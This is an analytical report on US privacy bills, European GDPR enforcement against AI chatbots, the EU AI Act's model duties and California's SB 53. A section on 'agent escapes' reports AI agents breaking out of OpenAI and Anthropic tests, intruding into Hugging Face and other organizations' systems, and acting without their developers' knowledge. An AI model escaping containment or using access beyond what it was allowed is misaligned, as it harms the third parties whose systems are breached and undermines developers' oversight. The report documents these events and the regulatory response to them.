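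The bill would give individuals no right to sue, and it would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. Lawyers at Paul Weiss think this wording could displace more than privacy statutes and also block state common-law claims against companies that lose data through carelessness. Osano, another privacy software company, calls the bill an absolute ceiling.

At a hearing on 3 June, Pallone said that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and Californians from deleting their files at every data broker with one request. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC objected to its limit on data collection. Companies could collect only what is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose, but they could disclose almost any purpose in a policy that few people read. Kat Cammack of Florida, one of two Republicans who also had doubts, said that companies should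 have to ask before they share people's data, which the bill would require only for sensitive data.

LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) shows the bill still in committee at the end of August, with eleven listed sponsors, all Republicans. Bracy (2026) reports in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January 2027. Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, is then in line to succeed Guthrie. In *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, Keith (2026) expects Democratic control to change the committee's work substantially.

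Narrower privacy bills have got further than the SECURE Data Act. On 30 July a Senate committee voted 22–0 for a bill to protect health data that HIPAA leaves out, such as data from watches and health apps, according to Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee*. In June the House passed a children's online safety package. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) describes a bipartisan deal that added privacy and data broker provisions and addressed Democrats' concerns about state laws. Two senators whose own bill the House had weakened called the package "dead on arrival", as Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* reports. Neither the health data bill nor the package had become law by the time of those reports. Their progress fits the older American habit of legislating for one kind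 of data at a time.

### Whether filling the gap delayed a federal law

Davis and Marotta-Wurgler's study of privacy policies found that many companies extended European terms to Americans. The two were unsure how this would affect federal reform. Davis told NYU Law that it might give Congress something to build on, or might take "some of the wind out of the sails of reformers" by making reform less necessary. State laws might also either help or hinder a federal law.

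There is good evidence that state laws gave Congress something to build on. Companies had long asked for one national framework, and every new state law gave them another reason to. The SECURE Data Act takes much of its structure from Virginia's law. Its drafters defend the lack of a right to sue on the grounds that the state "consensus framework" has none either, according to the IAPP's analysis of the bill. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce told members at the June hearing that "the model is proven", according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). The mild state laws therefore prepared the way for a mild federal bill that would also abolish the strict ones, a disappointing result for reformers who hoped California's law would become the national standard.

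Europe's influence on the federal bills is harder to see. Some of their vocabulary came from the GDPR by way of the states, but Guthrie presented his bill as an alternative to European regulation and said that America's competitor was China.

The evidence that outside law reduced the pressure for reform is mixed. One way it could have done so is by making people feel well enough protected to stop asking for a federal law, but there is little sign of this. EPIC and the ACLU are still campaigning for one, and the main objections to the bills of 2022 and 2024 concerned preemption, lawsuits and civil rights. Nobody prominent argued that Google's worldwide privacy policy had made a statute unnecessary.

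A strict state law also gives some members of Congress a reason to oppose a federal bill that would override it. This happened in 2022, when the Speaker and the only two committee members who opposed the federal privacy bill all came from California. European law could not have had this effect, since no federal bill would take European rights away from American voters. Companies that voluntarily offered Americans European terms probably did much less than California's statute to delay a federal one.

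State privacy laws cannot be the whole reason Congress has passed no general privacy law, because it also passed none in the decades before 2018, when no state had one. In 2015 Blackburn, then in the House, led a data breach bill that also failed, and critics had objected that it would override stronger state breach laws. Comprehensive bills have come closer to passing since 2018, and the best result so far is a nearly unanimous committee vote in 2022. The evidence covers only one country and eight years, so nobody can say whether Congress would have acted sooner if California had not acted.

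The spread of state laws has since made the same trade harder. A federal ceiling would have displaced five states' comprehensive laws in 2022. It would now displace 24, including several that legislators have just strengthened. Companies now have more reason to want a single rule, but more members of Congress have a state law to defend.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, though they will still need President Trump's signature and some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. They could write a bill that sets a minimum standard and leaves stricter state laws in force. But companies want a federal statute mainly to replace the state laws, and such a bill would add another law to the 24 they already have.

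## European privacy orders against AI chatbots

European regulators began applying the GDPR to chatbots in 2023, starting with Italy. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT four months after OpenAI launched it, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country until it had made changes. Some of those changes applied to users everywhere, others only in Europe or only in Italy.

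### Why Italy restricted ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading the press reports. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

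Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision to fine OpenAI, lists the original objections. OpenAI had not told users, or non-users whose data it had collected, how it used their data. It had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it set a minimum of 13.

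The objection about training was the most far-reaching, because it concerned how OpenAI had built the product. The company told the Garante that more than 99 percent of the data for the main stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Those pages contain much personal information, and OpenAI said it could not exclude all of it in advance because the models needed it to learn how language works. A company cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned on the web for consent. The alternative under the GDPR is "legitimate interest", which lets a company use data without permission if its reasons outweigh the person's interests, though the person can then object.

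OpenAI had 20 days to answer or face a GDPR fine. It blocked access from Italy within about two days. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, though he believed it complied with privacy law.

### What OpenAI changed, and for whom

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the regulator set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April to have the restriction suspended. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required several of the new tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI could decide whether to offer them elsewhere. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the emergency order.

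Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia* (2023) reproduces the Garante's list of what OpenAI had done. The list, OpenAI's announcement and its later letters to the regulator together show who received each of the main changes.

| Change | Who received it |
|---|---|
| A notice explaining how OpenAI trains its models on personal data | Everyone, in Europe and elsewhere |
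| A setting that keeps new conversations out of training | All ChatGPT users |
| An online form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, open to non-users | People in Europe |
| A screen on which existing users had to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent | Users in Italy |
| Age verification by an outside company, Yoti, using a selfie, an identity document or a credit card | Users in Italy |

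Americans therefore got the same explanation as Europeans, but OpenAI recognized a right to object only for people in Europe. Pinterest had done much the same in 2018, when it showed Americans a list of GDPR rights they did not have.

The training setting is the best evidence in the Italian case for a de facto Brussels effect. OpenAI's *New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT* announced it for all users shortly before the service returned to Italy. The post did not mention the Garante, and it described the setting as easier than an existing opt-out process. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade* (2024) attributes the setting to pressure from regulators. Customers probably influenced the decision too, because OpenAI announced in the same post that it was preparing a business version that would not train on customers' data by default. At first, anyone who used the setting lost their chat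 history, but OpenAI separated the two choices in April 2024.

Age verification is the clearest case of a change that OpenAI made only where a regulator demanded it. The company assessed and adopted the Yoti system only for users in Italy. Each check adds a step that may drive users away, so OpenAI had a reason not to extend the system to countries that did not require it.

None of these measures changed what the models had already learned. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people and offered to delete the information instead. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) pointed out that nobody knew whether the company had collected its existing training data lawfully, or whether it would delete that data on request. The Garante let ChatGPT return without ordering OpenAI to retrain its models.

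### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante continued its inquiry and on 2 November 2024 fined OpenAI 15 million euros. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. OpenAI had tried to meet an earlier demand for a campaign by giving a newspaper interview and running advertisements, but it had not agreed the content with the Garante first.

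OpenAI argued, as part of its defense, that the GDPR had not applied when it released ChatGPT. It described the November 2022 launch as a research preview that it had not aimed at Europe, and said its obligations began once Europeans discovered and started using the service. The Garante disagreed, and found that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis before it started training, and that its privacy policy was only in English and gave no information to non-users.

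The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. It ruled that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act against it. OpenAI formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission recognized the subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have sent the case to Ireland.

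The Garante had sent Ireland only the ongoing violations and kept those it considered finished before February 2024. The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which says a pending case moves to the new lead regulator. The opinion concerned "mainly" continuing violations, and the judge took that word to mean it could also cover finished ones.

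*Establish, Then Escape*, a critique of the judgment in *European Law Blog*, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement when a company launches a product. The worry is reasonable because, on the court's view, a developer could launch in Europe without an office there, open one in a country of its choice during an inquiry, and so take the case away from the regulator that began it. The new lead regulator could still punish the company, but only if it decided to pursue the earlier violations.

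Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, although Spanish, Polish, French and German authorities had opened inquiries. The Garante had not yet said whether it would appeal. Its emergency order had more effect in four weeks than its fine did in three years. The order cut OpenAI off from Italian users, but OpenAI never had to pay the fine because the court suspended it in March 2025 in return for a guarantee.

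The same article argues that OpenAI would not have set up a European office, or written a separate privacy policy for Europe, without regulators' pressure. That may be true of the policy, but OpenAI told the Garante that it was already working on the Irish subsidiary before the March 2023 data leak, so the office is weaker evidence of the regulators' influence.

### Meta and X: training on Europeans' posts

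The next two disputes concerned social media companies that wanted to train models on what their users had written. The Irish regulator handled both because Meta and X have their European headquarters in Dublin.

Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the European Economic Area. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish regulator, it agreed to pause. The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position, which the board issued in December 2024. Meta started training in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, and measures to remove identifying details and filter the models' answers.

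According to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, these conditions bore little resemblance to Meta's original proposal. The safeguards improved, but Meta may still use Europeans' public posts unless they object, and most people never use objection forms. In 2025 the Garante reminded Italians of their right to object. *Italian DSA on AI and social platforms* (Boschetti, 2025) notes that this right also covers people without a Meta account.

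X did not consult the regulator to the same extent. In July 2024 X turned on a setting that let it train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on users' posts. Euroconsumers (2024), a consumer group that complained about the practice, cites an *Irish Independent* report that the regulator was "surprised" by the move. People who used only the mobile app could not turn the setting off.

In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order, the first time a lead regulator had used this power in an AI case. X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and in September it made that commitment permanent, which ended the case. The commitment did not settle whether X could train on later posts. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

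### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

Italy used its emergency power again in January 2025, against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. People had downloaded the app millions of times within a few days (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante restricted their processing of Italian users' data, and the restriction was still in force in March 2026. A regulator can shut a company out of its market with such an order, but the order does not improve the product for anyone if the company has little to lose there.

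| Case | What the regulator wanted | What changed | Where | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Information, a way to object and age checks | OpenAI added all three | Partly worldwide, partly Europe or Italy only | 29 days from order to return |
| ChatGPT fine, 2024 | 15 million euros and an information campaign | Nothing, because a court annulled the decision | Nowhere | 16 months from fine to annulment |
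| Meta, 2024 | A pause in training on public posts | Meta paused, then resumed with more safeguards | European Economic Area | About 11 months |
| X, 2024 | An end to training Grok on Europeans' posts | X gave up using three months of posts | European Economic Area | About a month after the court application |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | An end to processing Italians' data | The companies made no agreed changes | Italy | Still in force after more than a year |

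### Products that reached Europe late

Regulators do not always have to issue an order, because companies sometimes hold a product back from Europe themselves.

| Product | What happened in the EU | The company's reason | The official reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | Left out of the wide launch in May 2023, released in July | Google said that it was still answering privacy regulators' questions | In June the Irish regulator said that Google had not given it a detailed briefing or a privacy assessment |
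| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | Withheld in June 2024, released in a text-only form in March 2025 | Meta said that without Europeans' posts the assistant would be second-rate | The Irish regulator welcomed Meta's decision to pause training |
| Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple devices | Withheld from iPhones in 2024, released in April 2025 | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, which it said could force it to weaken users' security | Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Apple had in effect admitted to limiting competition |

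A company that delays a product has an interest in blaming the regulator, since disappointed customers may then press for looser rules. Meta's explanation for the delay now looks weak, because it launched the assistant in Europe two months before it began training on Europeans' posts, so it evidently did not need the posts to launch.

### Which parts of an AI service can be split by region

OpenAI could block a single country within days and show an age check only to Italians, just as website owners in 2018 easily limited written rights to Europeans. The notice and the training setting went to everyone, probably because they cost little and some customers wanted them. Americans gained both from the Italian order, but no law required OpenAI to keep offering them.

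A developer can leave Europeans' posts out of its training data, which protects those Europeans wherever people use the resulting model. A European rule about whose data a company may use can therefore affect a product sold worldwide, but Americans who use that product gain no new protection, because the developer can still train on their posts.

The trained model is the hardest part of a chatbot to split into European and non-European versions. A developer that had to remove personal data from a finished model would need to retrain it or suppress the information in its answers, and a separate European version would mean paying for some of that work twice. In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board listed deletion of an unlawfully trained model among the measures that regulators could order. None of the orders against OpenAI, Meta, X or DeepSeek required deletion. Regulators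 asked for changes to notices, settings and future training data, which companies could make for Europe alone, so these cases do not show what a developer would do if a European rule required changes to the model itself.

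## The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, a general AI law that entered into force in August 2024, regulates the trained models that the privacy orders left unchanged. The developer of a very large model must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties are a small part of the Act. The rest bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires chatbots to tell users that they are not human. It also sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements but kept the duties for large models.

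### When an American developer has to comply

The Act's rules for models apply to a developer, wherever it is based, when it places a model on the EU market. This means supplying the model there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not it charges. A San Francisco company does this when it sells a Munich firm access to its model or opens a free chatbot to users in France, and it must first appoint a representative in the EU.

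Cases that involve several companies are harder. The Commission issued guidelines on them in July 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. PPC Land reports that, under the guidelines, a developer that builds its model into its own product has duties for both. If another company builds a product on the model and sells it in Europe, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. An American developer can therefore avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe and forbidding its customers to take it there. Some companies might do this, since Google, Meta and Apple have held back AI products from Europe for months.

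A website can limit GDPR rights to its European users, but the AI Act's model duties apply to the model itself. If a developer sells the same model in France and Ohio, a test of whether it can help someone make a nerve agent covers both markets. This is one reason some scholars expect a Brussels effect for AI. The developer can still vary safeguards, such as filters and identity checks, by country.

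The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. US laws and bills usually set a threshold ten times higher. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

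The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to EUbusiness. Models released since then must comply from release, but those already on the market have until 2 August 2027. Developers replace their leading models so often that many of the older ones may be withdrawn before that deadline.

### What the Act requires

The Act sets four duties for developers of all general-purpose models and adds four for those whose models pose systemic risk.

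| Duty | Models covered | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Document how the developer built and tested the model | All, except some open-source models | The Commission's AI Office, on request |
| Explain the model's abilities and limits | All, except some open-source models | Companies that build products on it |
| Adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law | All | The AI Office can check it |
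| Summarize the content used for training | All | The public |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | Systemic risk only | The AI Office |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only | The AI Office |
| Track and report serious incidents | Systemic risk only | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack | Systemic risk only | The AI Office can check it |

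The exemption for open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, is narrow. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), it does not cover models with systemic risk, and even exempt developers must meet the copyright and training-summary duties.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main systemic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Americans gain most directly from the training summary, because developers publish it and Americans can read it as easily as Europeans can. The other results mostly go to regulators or business customers, so Americans benefit from them only if the developer makes the model safer and sells the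 same version in the US.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is required or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts filled in the detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

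Under the safety chapter, a developer takes these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that sets out in advance how it will assess risks, which levels of risk it will accept and what safeguards it will use. It gives the AI Office a copy and reviews the framework at least once a year.
2. It tests the model for at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must usually involve independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
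3. It compares the results with the levels in its framework. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, holds the model back or withdraws it.
4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model that justifies the decision to release it.
5. It watches for problems after release and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

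The Act requires only evaluation and adversarial testing, and its preamble mentions both internal and external testing. The firm expectation of outside evaluators comes from the Code, so a developer that has not signed it could argue that its own tests are enough. However, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act.

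| American developers | Position on the Code |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, Writer | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Refused |

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI objected mainly to the copyright chapter. The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

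Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi. A developer that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says it must show compliance by other means. So Meta has the same legal duties as Google but no agreed way to prove it has met them.

It is hard to show that the Code changed what American developers do. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and Meta followed in early 2025, after companies had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul. Meta published a framework but refused to sign the Code, so the Seoul promise explains the frameworks better than European law does. California now also requires frontier developers to publish them, so any later change could be due to California's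 law rather than the Code.

The Code's more original demands are reports to the AI Office and outside review. Because the reports are mostly confidential, the public cannot easily tell whether signatories have changed their tests, in Europe or elsewhere. The training summaries are easier to check. By late August 2026, a year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

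### The Commission's powers and its first requests

For the first year the AI Office could only advise developers and ask for cooperation. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is greater. A developer with 20 billion euros in revenue could face a fine of up to 600 million euros, somewhat less than the maximum under the GDPR.

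An implementing regulation took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how developers must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can see the file and respond before being fined.

The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, so a developer cannot move a case to another country's regulator by opening an office there, as OpenAI did with Italy's ChatGPT case. The Commission has a small staff for this work; according to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office.

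The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. One set asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to the companies that had not published training summaries. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

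Virkkunen had announced that such requests would be mandatory from August, but those sent to OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been fully binding. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, reports that the first letter was headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request about AI systems under the Office's direct control, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. For models, it describes a separate power under Article 91 of the Act to require documents, which does not distinguish between simple and binding requests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the form of the letters was not public. Both companies answered, so the Commission has not had to settle what happens if a developer refuses.

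### The agent escapes of summer 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the software around them, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes those cases to a configuration error at a testing partner, which left Claude connected to the real internet.

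The Commission first responded with a warning on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told companies to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him saying that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 9 October the Commission convened its expert panel to discuss the loss-of-control incidents.

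*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies further questions on 6 November. ECO reports that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were responsible. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, a company that intends to comply can still fail to report incidents.

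The Commission received the replies on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no finding of a violation and no fine.

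Italy's regulator restricted ChatGPT ten days after the 2023 data leak. The AI Office has spent more than three months asking questions about events that many people would consider more serious. It may be slower partly because formal proceedings are new to it, but it also has to decide whether the Act covers what happened.

### Whether the Act covers tests

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Legal experts therefore dispute the Commission's power to investigate, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests.

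An unnamed Commission official acknowledged the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews reported that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the attack affected customers in the EU, though Hardwareluxx reported that other customers' models and data were untouched.

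The comparison explains why a government would want to act, but it is a weak reading of the law. The model duties depend on a developer supplying a model to the market, and a program that breaks into a European company's servers has not been supplied to anyone. The Commission has two better arguments. First, the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and agents loose on the internet are arguably operating in those conditions, even though nobody intended it. Second, Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources described the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research.

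The Article 55 argument is strongest if the model in the test was already on sale in Europe, because its developer already owed those duties for it. The argument is much weaker for an unreleased model, since the duties apply to each model separately. The case may therefore depend on which models were involved and whether Europeans could use them. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

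### What the EU delayed and what it kept

In July 2025, large European and American companies asked for a pause in the AI Act. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Rules | What the Omnibus did | Start date |
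|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Delayed by 16 months | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Delayed by a year | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Kept | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Kept | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Kept, with extra time for generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for those systems |
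| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Added | 2 December 2026 |

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the high-risk obligations themselves have not changed. But nobody has had to comply with them yet, and lawmakers could make the delay permanent by amending the rules again before they take effect.

The new ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes covers general-purpose image tools as well as apps built to make them. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that it applies when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of a system's design and the provider lacks reliable safeguards. Terms of use that forbid the images would probably not be enough. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to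 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide revenue.

The EU was therefore willing to postpone rules for a very large number of employers, banks and manufacturers, many of them European, but not rules for a few model developers, most of them American. The developers are easier to regulate because few European voters work for them. Treating the two groups differently also leaves the EU open to the charge that it singles out American companies.

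### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has made that charge since early 2025. That February, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August, the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi. Later that month, President Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission replied that regulating economic activity on its own territory was the EU's sovereign right.

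American pressure probably contributed to the delay, but it was not the only cause. European manufacturers and AI companies also wanted more time, and the technical standards for meeting the high-risk rules were late. The delay did not help the American developers most exposed to the Act, because the model duties went ahead on schedule. If Washington aimed to protect OpenAI and Google from those duties, it had failed by August 2026.

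The Commission can now also point out that American authorities are investigating the same companies. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on 14 October, and Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that several US states were investigating too. That makes it more difficult to present European questions about the escapes as an attack on American business. The Commission has so far only asked for information. A fine would be a harder test of that argument, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to raise tensions with Washington.

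### Models that a developer keeps for itself

A developer may also use a model internally for months without releasing it, for example to write software, run experiments or help build the next model. According to the Act's preamble, the model duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

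Both conditions leave room for argument. If an unreleased model writes much of the code behind a chatbot that Europeans pay for, the Commission could call that work essential to the service. The developer could reply that a tool used to build a product is not part of it, just as a carmaker does not place its factory robots on the market when it sells a car. The preamble helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

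Virkkunen told reporters that companies should not put systems they consider very dangerous on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer could follow that advice and still use the system internally. It would then have a good argument that it owed the AI Office no report on the model, and the Commission would have no product to withdraw from European users.

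## State safety laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

California's safety law for AI developers applies to any company that trains a large enough model, even if the company never sells it. It is less clear how far the EU's AI Act covers unsold models. California also requires the biggest developers to report regularly to the state on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

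Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits, a way to shut models down in an emergency and clearer liability for harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that requires transparency but does not impose regulatory control. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

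### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

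Every frontier developer must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and, when it releases a new model, publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments for each new model, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they must send the Office a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have duties under the law but would not face its fines.

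The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or an act such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

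### How a published promise becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the danger that a model used internally will get around oversight. The law does not set the thresholds or the safeguards. Similarly, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but need not hire an assessor.

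The company must then follow its framework. If it does not, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The company also must not mislead people about its compliance, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation.

SB 53 works much like the Safe Harbor arrangement for European data, except that joining Safe Harbor was voluntary, whereas large developers must publish a framework. Under both, a regulator has little to enforce when a company's promises are vague, and SB 53 gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. Its $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, while the maximum fine under the AI Act is at least 15 million euros.

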